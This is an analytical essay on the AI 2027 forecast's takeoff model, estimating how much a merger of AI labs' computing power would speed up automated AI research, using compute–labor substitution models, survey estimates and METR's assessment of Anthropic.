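The human-only times come from a thought experiment in which OpenBrain has built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. The same people must reach the next milestone, a superhuman researcher, with the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the time needed is zero. Otherwise, their median is four years.

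AI 2027 calculates the gap between an AI that matches the best human researcher and a superintelligent one by assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of all the research ever done improving AI's research ability by the same factor. Automating the median researcher takes about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and matching the best researcher takes five more, so total research grows by half, from 10 to 15 years' worth. The jump from the best researcher to a superintelligent one is twice as large as the jump from the median to the best, so the total must grow by half twice more, to about 34. Subtracting the 15 already done leaves 19 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace.

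This calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the next gap would take 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval is 2.3 to 380 years for that gap and 2.4 to a million years for the last one, though they think the upper end is probably too high.

### What the progress multiplier measures

The progress multiplier converts human-only time into calendar time. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AIs newer than 2024 as it would in five weeks without them. The comparison assumes that the company doesn't add a significant amount of compute in either case, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a limit of perhaps 1%. In the case without AI help, the company can still study AIs in experiments and use them to generate training data, but AIs may not choose, write or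 improve the experiments.

The gap from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher shows how the conversion works. At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human-only work would take 9.6 months. But the AIs improve along the way, so the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 and is about 11 at the halfway point. The time needed is then

4 years × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln(25/5) ≈ 0.4 years,

or just under five months. The published median is 0.3 years, slightly less because it includes the 15% chance that the gap takes no time. The same formula gives 3.6 months for the next gap and two months for the last, which matches the published figures.

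The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is about a year, because any of the gaps could be very long. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

The multipliers are guesses based on small surveys. For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed the ways such an AI would help and multiplied the gains together. This gave 417, which they thought too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. One of those methods relied on five current or former employees of AI companies. Both relied on eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who estimated how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher. Because both methods used the friends' estimates, their similar results support 25 less strongly than independent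 results would.

### A forecast without new chips

Kokotajlo and Lifland held compute fixed because they wanted to know whether better software alone could produce superintelligence. They list increases in training and experiment compute among the things they did not have time to model. When the host of AXRP suggested that the companies in this forecast "aren't getting any more chips, they're just using their chips better," Lifland agreed.

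This simplification is reasonable for most of the takeoff. The main exception is a merger, which within weeks adds as much compute as about nine months of ordinary growth.

The multiplier doesn't measure that gain either. To keep it comparable between companies, Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier as if the company had OpenBrain's researchers and the compute OpenBrain would have if past trends continued. Safer-1, the more transparent model OpenBrain builds during its slowdown, has a multiplier of 20, which would stay the same after the merger even if the new chips doubled the actual speed of research.

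The forecast does include a guess about how much a shortage of compute slows research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used to derive the multiplier of 25. They needed it because a researcher who works 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. They asked six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, whose work needs more compute.

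If every tenfold change in compute has the same proportional effect, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.4. The merger in AI 2027 would then make research 2.5^0.4 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Poll respondents also estimated the effect of having more compute, and their answers suggest a smaller gain. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median researcher expected ten times as much compute to make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. At the top of that range, the merger would make research about 1.3 times as fast.

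These people were imagining their own work, and they spend much of the day writing code and thinking. Extra chips should help more once AI does that work almost instantly. Elsewhere in the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a team that gets five times its usual share of the company's compute today might go 1.5 times as fast, since its chips would often sit idle while people finished the code. With superhuman coders, they think the team would go about five times as fast. That estimate is for one team working on the most valuable project, whereas a whole company would spend part of its new compute on less promising ideas, so its gain from a merger should be smaller than 2.5-fold.

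### Clues in the story

Readers can also look for the authors' judgment in the story, where OpenBrain and DeepCent do the same kind of research with different amounts of compute. The story allows two useful comparisons, but they give very different answers.

In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slower pace mainly to the compute deficit. Taken literally, this means that research speed is proportional to compute and that the merger makes research 2.5 times as fast. Under the rule from the surveys, half the compute would give DeepCent about 76% of OpenBrain's pace.

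DeepCent also has worse AI in August, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. At equal compute, this alone would make DeepCent 40% as fast as OpenBrain, so its shortage of chips should push it well below half. The figures are inconsistent under the forecast's definition of the multiplier. Perhaps AI 2027 uses the multiplier more loosely in its story, as a measure of a company's actual speed.

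By February 2028 the merged OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, but its research multiplier is only a third higher, at 200 compared with 150. If the difference in compute alone explained that gap, the merger would have made research only 1.2 times as fast.

A multiplier measures how much a company's AI helps and leaves out the direct effect of having more chips for experiments, so that conclusion would be wrong. By the survey rule, OpenBrain's chips would raise its speed from 200 to about 290 times that of unaided researchers with its usual compute. DeepCent's shortage would lower its speed from 150 to about 115, and American sabotage, which is slowing it by 40% by then, would reduce that to about 70. OpenBrain would then be going roughly four times as fast as DeepCent, before accounting for any slowdown from Chinese attacks.

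The multipliers also depend on where each company started. In December 2027 the two companies have AIs of "similar capability levels," but Kokotajlo and colleagues give no multipliers for that month. If both started at 25, the forecast's formula implies that OpenBrain needed to progress only 5% faster than DeepCent to reach 200 by the time DeepCent reached 150. If OpenBrain started at 20 and DeepCent at 30, OpenBrain needed to progress about 70% faster.

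Sabotage could account for most or all of either figure. Cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% in December and 40% in February, which would make an otherwise equal OpenBrain 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. Attacks also slow OpenBrain, but less. The merger would then explain little of OpenBrain's gain, although AI 2027 attributes it to OpenBrain's "massive compute advantage."

AI 2027's qualitative argument for that advantage is clearer than its numbers. It says that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model. In the scenario, AIs do all the research in both countries by December 2027, so neither country can rely on exceptional people to compensate. In September, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 already do a year's worth of thinking every week but are "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments," a shortage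 that a merger would relieve.

### The two endings compared

AI 2027 puts superintelligence in December 2027 in the race ending, which has no merger, and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, which has one. The delay comes from OpenBrain shutting down Agent-4 and building Safer-1, not from the merger, which makes up for part of the lost time.

A closer comparison of the two endings starts from the point where their AIs are equally capable. Safer-2, which arrives in January 2028, roughly matches Agent-4 in October 2027. From that level, OpenBrain takes about three months to reach superintelligence with the merger's chips, and about two months without them in the race ending.

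The takeoff forecast gives nearly the same time as the slowdown ending. Starting from a multiplier of 70, about where Agent-4 was in October, its median path to superintelligence takes 2.9 months on a fixed supply of chips. So in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain advances about as fast as the forecast predicts without a merger. AI 2027 may assume that safety work and cyberdefense used up the gain from the merger, or it may use dates that suit the story. It also gives dates only to the month, which could easily hide a difference of a few weeks.

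AI 2027 has no version of the slowdown ending without the merger, so the merger's effect has to be estimated. If the merger makes research 1.4 times as fast, the five months from November to April would have taken about seven without it, and superintelligence would have arrived around June. By that estimate, the slowdown alone would delay OpenBrain by six months, and the merger recovers two of them.

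The president in the story cares more about the lead over China than about the date. In August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, so even a modest speedup could decide who is ahead.

### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines the earlier forecasts of timelines and takeoff in one simulation, with compute as an input. In this model, a merger would be a sudden increase in the leading project's supply of chips.

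In the model, as Lifland explained on AXRP, the number of experiments a project can run depends on its coding labor and experiment compute. Multiplying that number by research taste gives research effort, so a project with twice as much taste learns twice as much from the same chips. Research effort adds up over time, and each further improvement in software requires more of it than the last.

In the equations, the rate of experiments X depends on experiment compute C and coding labor L, each measured relative to today:

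X = [α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155 by default.

The weight α sets the relative importance of compute. The exponent of 0.65 gives compute diminishing returns even when nothing else is scarce. Because ρ is negative, a project cannot make up for a lack of chips with unlimited coding, or the reverse.

Under these defaults, once AI has made coding labor extremely abundant, the labor term shrinks to almost nothing and X grows in proportion to C^0.65. A merger that immediately increased experiment compute 2.5-fold would then make research roughly 2.5^0.65 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. The gain is smaller while people still do most of the coding. Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labor would speed up research perhaps 15-fold in the model, which implies that α is about 0.66. With that value and today's amount of coding labor, the same increase in compute would make research about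 1.5 times as fast.

At a given level of AI ability, a merged project would keep this advantage until the algorithms approached their limits, so it would move through the same stages of software progress 1.8 times as fast. On the older forecast's median path, going from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence takes five and a half months, which the merger would shorten to three.

In a slower takeoff the merger would save more time, but never more than nine months unless the merged company's compute also grew faster afterwards. The merger gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute, but an unmerged OpenBrain would have the same amount after nine months of ordinary growth, and by then it would also have done nine more months of research. If superintelligence were two years away, dividing that time by 1.8 would imply a saving of almost 11 months, which exceeds this limit.

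A merger would also let OpenBrain train larger models, which the equation for experiments leaves out. This matters less late in a takeoff, when algorithms improve faster. If chips and algorithms contribute equally to ordinary progress, nine months' growth in compute improves models as much as nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 20, OpenBrain makes that much algorithmic progress in two weeks, and training a larger model could easily take longer than that.

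### How the new model changed the forecasts

AI Futures Project compared the two models using Lifland's estimates. The new model's date for the superhuman coder was about five years later than the old one's. About one of those years came from adding experiment compute as an input to software progress, since the old timelines model had included only labor. Another year came from slower projected growth in compute and in the number of researchers.

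The old timelines model also contained an error that anyone estimating the effect of a merger could repeat. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the AI was in use. But researchers who work twice as fast also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. A merged OpenBrain would similarly reach the harder problems sooner, so its 1.8-fold advantage would shorten the time needed for a particular improvement but would not multiply its growth rate by 1.8 in every later year.

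The median takeoff also became slower. In the old model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. This figure is very uncertain, since the doublings speed up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

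Growing compute makes very slow takeoffs less likely in the new model. In the old model, a project whose software progress stalled could remain stuck for decades, which is why its forecast dates ran past 2100. A merger might not be enough for such a project, because it would provide only one large increase in compute and the project might need several.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were somewhat more confident in their forecasts because they had better modeling and evidence. That month's change to the takeoff model added time for training new systems. This could make a merger more useful, because more chips would shorten that training if OpenBrain could connect enough of them in one place.

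The group's 2026 updates also change where a merger in November 2027 would fall in the takeoff. In AI 2027, the merger comes eight months after the superhuman coder arrives, when most of the takeoff is over. In the August update, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027. On that timeline, a merger that month would come near the start of the takeoff, with much more research left to speed up.

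### Objections to the takeoff models

Some critics think that compute drives AI progress far more than research talent does. They think experiments matter more than the number or quality of researchers, and that many better algorithms are adaptations to larger amounts of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies pay their best researchers enormous salaries, and that AI keeps getting better with a fixed amount of compute. The employees they surveyed also expected a company of top researchers to improve algorithms about six times as fast as a company of median ones with the same chips.

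These replies are good evidence that talent matters, but they do not show that chips matter little. If the critics are right, takeoff will be slower than in AI 2027 and a merger will speed it up by a larger factor. People who doubt the one-year takeoff because of compute therefore have more reason to take a merger seriously than those who forecast it.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI make a more specific objection about diminishing returns, based on r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without new chips. Erdil and Barnett argue that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, and that any acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of r is 4, while the forecaster Tom Davidson's estimate had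 fallen from 2 to 1.2 by the time they wrote.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old AI. They think this misses abilities that the old algorithms could hardly have reached with any amount of compute. Their point is plausible, but such abilities are hard to measure, and the group's later model gives a less aggressive result. If r is near 1, a merger could sustain progress for a while when software alone would slow down.

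Another objection uses Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI automates 95% of research and people must do the rest at their old pace, research can go at most 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, so a company needs fewer of them to make the same discovery. This answers the simple version of the objection, because the remaining work can shrink. But a company that learns more from each experiment still benefits from running more of them.

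METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses equations in which AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it. The speedup is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI can do, so labor is 100 times as productive at 99% automation. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, so it is best read as a check on the more complicated model.

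The two models also differ on when chips are most valuable. METR's model multiplies labor by compute, each raised to a fixed power (a Cobb–Douglas function), so a merger would speed up research by the same percentage whether a thousand people or a million AIs were doing it. In the AI Futures Model, the gain grows from about 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold as coding becomes abundant. The difference is small at the default settings, but it would be large if experiments were much harder to replace with labor than AI Futures Project assumes.

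## How much extra computing power speeds up AI research

If AIs do all the research and run on the same chips as their experiments, a developer with 2.5 times as much compute might work 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast. The speedup depends on how much of the additional research repeats other research, which forecasters have mostly guessed at. While people still do much of the work, the speedup also depends on how well careful thinking can replace experiments. The first study to estimate this from AI companies' data got opposite answers from two versions of its model.

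### A simple model of research speed

AI research takes labor and experiments. Labor here means planning, coding and interpreting results, whether people or AIs do it, and experiments need compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how the two produce better algorithms:

speed of software progress = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, K is its experiment compute and L is its labor. The function F combines compute and labor into a single amount of research effort, and θ is a constant.

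The exponent φ describes how research gets easier or harder as algorithms improve. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already used the easy ideas.

The exponent λ sets the duplication penalty. When a company doubles its labor and its experiments, some of the new teams will test ideas that other teams are already testing, and some will have to guess at results that aren't in yet. If λ is 1, no effort is wasted, and doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. If λ is 0.5, doubling both makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, and the company needs four times as much of each to double the speed.

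Inside F is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so a company short of chips can compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and additional thinking eventually achieves almost nothing without more experiments. If σ is exactly 1, F becomes the Cobb–Douglas function K^γ × L^(1−γ), which METR used in its simple timelines model.

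F has constant returns to scale for any σ, so a company that multiplies both inputs by the same number multiplies its research effort by that number. λ then determines how much faster its research goes.

### More chips for experiments only

Suppose a merger gives a developer 2.5 times as much experiment compute but no extra labor. This is roughly what would happen if people still did most of the thinking and the rivals' researchers did not join the developer. The table shows how much faster research would go if labor and compute are equally important today (γ = 0.5) and λ is 1.

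| Elasticity σ | Speedup with today's labor | Speedup with 1,000 times today's labor |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.50 |
| 0.83 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2.58 | 1.68 | 1.02 |

With today's labor, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute has little effect on how much extra compute speeds up research, unless it is very low. It matters far more once AI has made labor abundant. If labor and compute are complements, a developer with a thousand times as much labor is limited by how many experiments it can run, so running 2.5 times as many makes its research up to 2.5 times as fast. If they are good substitutes, the AIs have already found ways around the compute shortage, and the new chips speed up research by about 2%.

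A duplication penalty reduces all of these gains. At λ = 0.5, a 2.5-fold speedup in the table becomes 1.58-fold, and a 1.43-fold speedup becomes 1.20-fold.

### More chips for AI researchers too

By the time of the merger in AI 2027, AIs do all the research, and every copy needs chips to run. A developer with 2.5 times as much compute can run 2.5 times as many copies and experiments. Research effort therefore rises 2.5-fold, and research speed rises by a factor of 2.5^λ. The elasticity no longer affects the result, because both inputs grow by the same proportion.

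| Duplication penalty λ | Speedup | Time for research that used to take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 9.1 months |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.6 months |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 months |

In the model, the developer has no reason to split its chips differently after the merger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that an AI company divides its resources to get as much research as possible. With constant returns, the split that was best before the merger is still best with 2.5 times as many chips.

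If people still did half of the labor and the rivals' staff did not join, total labor would rise only 1.75-fold. In a Cobb–Douglas model where compute has a weight of 0.45, research effort would then rise about 2.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

Few people have tried to estimate λ for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu leave it for future work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that 30 times as many AI researchers working in parallel would triple the speed of research, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. If labor has a weight of 0.55, their guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.6, and a merger would make research 1.7 times as fast. The true λ may be higher, because they assumed the additional researchers would be short of compute for experiments.

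In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt reasons that if a company's employees worked X times as fast and had X times as much experiment compute, progress would be X times as fast, which amounts to a λ of 1. But a merger mostly adds workers rather than making them faster, and Greenblatt considers extra workers much less useful than faster ones. A λ of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore seems a reasonable guess, though there is very little evidence for it.

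### Why a merger doesn't decide whether progress accelerates

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which in turn find better algorithms. A merger speeds up this feedback loop but does not change whether it accelerates by itself.

Let m be the factor by which the merger multiplies compute. At any level of A, the merged developer can run m times as many experiments and use m times as much AI labor as it could without the merger. It progresses m^λ times as fast at that level, so getting from any level of A to any higher one takes 1/m^λ as long.

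Progress accelerates if each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. The merger divides every doubling time by m^λ, so the ratio between successive doubling times stays the same. If the first doubling takes six months without a merger and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 27 months. With a merger, m = 2.5 and λ = 0.5, the first doubling takes 3.8 months and all ten take 17. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the one before, the merger shortens ten doublings from more than 16 years to about 10.5, but progress still slows down.

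Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for software progress to explode with a fixed supply of chips:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1.

None of these conditions includes the amount of compute. The condition for substitutes is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the measure of returns to research that the takeoff forecast's critics at Epoch AI used. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also separates r from the initial speedup that comes from automating research. A merger acts like a larger initial speedup.

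The duplication penalty appears in two of the conditions. A high λ makes a merger more useful, but it also makes progress more likely to accelerate without one. A merger may therefore save the largest share of the remaining time in scenarios where little time remains.

If labor and compute are complements, the supply of chips limits research effort even when labor is unlimited. That limit is proportional to compute, so a merger raises it 2.5-fold. A project that had nearly stalled for lack of compute for experiments would speed up, then slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

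### Opposite answers from company data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its research costs as low as possible, its response to prices shows how well compute can replace people. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. The elasticity is 2 if the company responds by giving each employee four times as much compute, and close to 0 if it barely changes that amount.

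They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two are good substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and companies used far more of it per employee.

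The other version counts near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the company's largest training runs. Compute became cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional labor is useless without additional experiments.

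A rough measure of experiment compute weakens both estimates. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the estimate based on near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu write "could be badly wrong." If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data cannot show how companies respond when it does.

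The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also less stable than its standard error suggests. With data only from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so labor and compute could be complements. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but in their model a shortage of compute can stop an intelligence explosion at 0.89 and not at 2.58.

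In the version with near-frontier experiments, a merged company would have to choose between faster research and a larger model. With 2.5 times as much research compute, it could run 2.5 times as many near-frontier experiments only if its largest training run stayed the same size. If it also made that run 2.5 times as large, each near-frontier experiment would need 2.5 times as much compute, and the number of experiments would not change.

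### Davidson's case against a strong bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calculates how fast research could go with unlimited labor and no new chips. He gives labor and compute equal weight and computes the maximum speed for different values of ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Maximum speed with unlimited labor, relative to today |
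|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI argued for a strong bottleneck by citing one study that found an elasticity of 0.7 in American manufacturing. The same elasticity in AI research would mean that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast.

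Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and a limit below 30 somewhat implausible. With unlimited labor, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimize every part of its software. Most of these options have no good equivalent in a washing machine factory. In economic studies, the ratio of workers to capital also usually changes only about twofold, whereas an AI takeoff could multiply labor by thousands. The added workers in those studies are no smarter or faster than the existing ones.

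Davidson also argues that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability. Skeptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the past ten years, as the compute used in the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving.

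This reply is a good argument against an elasticity near zero. The rest of the case depends more on intuition, because Davidson partly infers ρ from his own sense of how fast research could go, informed by conversations with AI researchers. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. One of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, 0.89, is in that range, but their main estimates are far outside it.

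Even a weak compute bottleneck makes a merger more valuable as takeoff proceeds. At ρ = −0.2, increasing only the compute for experiments by a factor of 2.5 speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 with today's labor, 2.1 with a thousand times as much labor, and 2.3 with a hundred thousand times as much. Forethought likewise expects a shortage of compute to matter mostly in the later stages of takeoff.

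Davidson puts the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year, without more hardware.

### Estimates from 2026

The newer estimates mostly use Cobb–Douglas functions, in which the exponent on compute determines the value of additional experiments. Greenblatt's best guess in the Redwood Research post is that algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, though he also considers compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A merger that gave experiments 2.5 times as much compute without changing labor would make research 1.5 times as fast under his best guess, and between 1.3 and 1.9 times as fast across that range.

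*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a cruder method to get 0.3, the low end of the range. Labor accounts for about 70% of American research and development spending, which leaves 30% for everything else. AI companies spend a far larger share of their money on equipment than most laboratories do, so 0.3 is probably too low for them.

Anthropic's statements imply a much higher weight for compute. When it announced Mythos Preview, it reported that the model made employees about four times as productive, and said that doubling the overall speed of AI progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs. On that basis, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. If that takes a 40-fold increase in labor, labor has a weight of about 0.25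 and compute has 0.75, and the merger would make research twice as fast.

Greenblatt is very skeptical of that claim and thinks about 5.3-fold would be enough. It is also unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity. Employees who do four times as many tasks do not necessarily get as much done as people working four times as fast, especially if they would have skipped some of those tasks without AI. Greenblatt estimated that AI was helping Anthropic about as much as if its employees worked 1.55 times as fast.

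A few months later, Kwa (2026) inferred a larger effect from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than double a researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the analysis.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

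Anthropic's recent progress is the closest thing to a real test of the model, although the company has not merged with anyone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they used to. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

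METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

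METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. Readers cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

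In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that AI makes algorithmic progress two to three times as fast and estimates how much labor this would require. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, labor must increase by the square of the speedup, or four- to ninefold. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so after several months of acceleration the necessary increase might be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

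The match is some evidence for equal weights, under which 2.5 times as many experiments would make research 1.6 times as fast. But the staff's figure is a weak check, because Anthropic's and Greenblatt's estimates for the same model earlier in the year were far apart.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that compute did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation and finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration if research compute rose in proportion to AI's help.

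In Greenblatt's equation, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labor if compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much if compute grows by the same factor. By this rough calculation, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale when both grow together, and 55% of the 80% that METR attributes to AI is 44%.

If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic has gone through something like a gradual merger, gaining AI labor and experiment compute at the same time. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can increase its research compute without making its training runs grow faster. But an incentive to add research compute is weaker evidence than a record of how Anthropic used its chips.

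METR's result is some evidence against very strong complementarity between labor and compute. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5 and they were equally important, unlimited labor could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra's central figures are above that limit, so Anthropic would have needed additional growth in experiment compute to reach them. The evidence cannot distinguish between milder possibilities, such as elasticities of 0.8 and 1.

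At λ = 0.5, a merger makes algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's weights, that would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast if training compute kept growing at its usual rate. Anthropic apparently gained a larger speedup than that in a year with its own AI and chips.

### Large experiments, waiting and duplicated work

In the model, researchers can divide compute into experiments of any size, but in practice some ideas need a large test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value was not obvious. It later became an important part of much larger models.

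A merger could help more with such ideas than the model implies. Suppose a test needs half of OpenBrain's original compute, and the company uses 35% of its compute for experiments. Before the merger, it would have to take chips from other work to run the test. After the merger, the same 35% share would equal almost 90% of its original compute, which is enough. The chips would still have to be close enough together to work on one test.

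Large tests may also matter more than Davidson's historical argument suggests. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. If so, some of the past decade's progress happened because training runs grew, and software may improve more slowly in a project that cannot keep making its training runs larger.

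Time spent waiting for runs to finish reduces the gain from a merger. Training proceeds in steps that depend on earlier steps, so beyond some point additional chips hardly shorten a run. If a fifth of a 12-month period is waiting that chips cannot shorten, the merged project needs 6.2 months instead of 4.8 at λ = 1, and 8.5 instead of 7.6 at λ = 0.5. As AI makes coding almost instant, waiting will take up a larger share of the remaining time. AI researchers can reduce the waiting by watching experiments as they run and stopping them once the result is clear, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect them to.

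The duplication penalty covers repeated work within one project, but rival labs also repeat one another's work. If the labs keep everything secret, OpenBrain gets nothing from its rivals' research before the merger, and taking their chips multiplies the research it can use by 2.5. If it already learns half of what they discover, through publications or employees who change jobs, it starts with 1.75 times its own research, and the merger multiplies this by only 1.4. At λ = 0.5, the merger would then make research 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.6 times as fast.

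In AI 2027, the other American companies are months behind OpenBrain, so much of their research probably repeats what it has already done, and the merger lets their compute go to new research instead. In a close race, the leader can learn more from its rivals while they are still independent. The leader would also get a one-time improvement in its algorithms when it gained access to its rivals' files, because each lab would have found some methods the others had missed.

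## How rivals and lost competition could offset the gain

Suppose a merger makes American AI research 1.6 times as fast. The merged project would lose the whole gain if poor management or foreign sabotage cut its speed by 38%. China might also respond by combining its own AI companies, which would shorten the American lead even if both countries sped up equally. In AI 2027, the merger helps OpenBrain pull ahead of DeepCent but also leads China to consider war.

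### What a larger lead is for

The president in AI 2027 merges the labs to protect the American lead. For this to work out well, three things have to be true:

- OpenBrain uses the larger lead to make its AI safer, since it can pause without DeepCent overtaking it.
- DeepCent cannot make up for having only a fifth of OpenBrain's compute.
- China does not attack to avoid falling behind.

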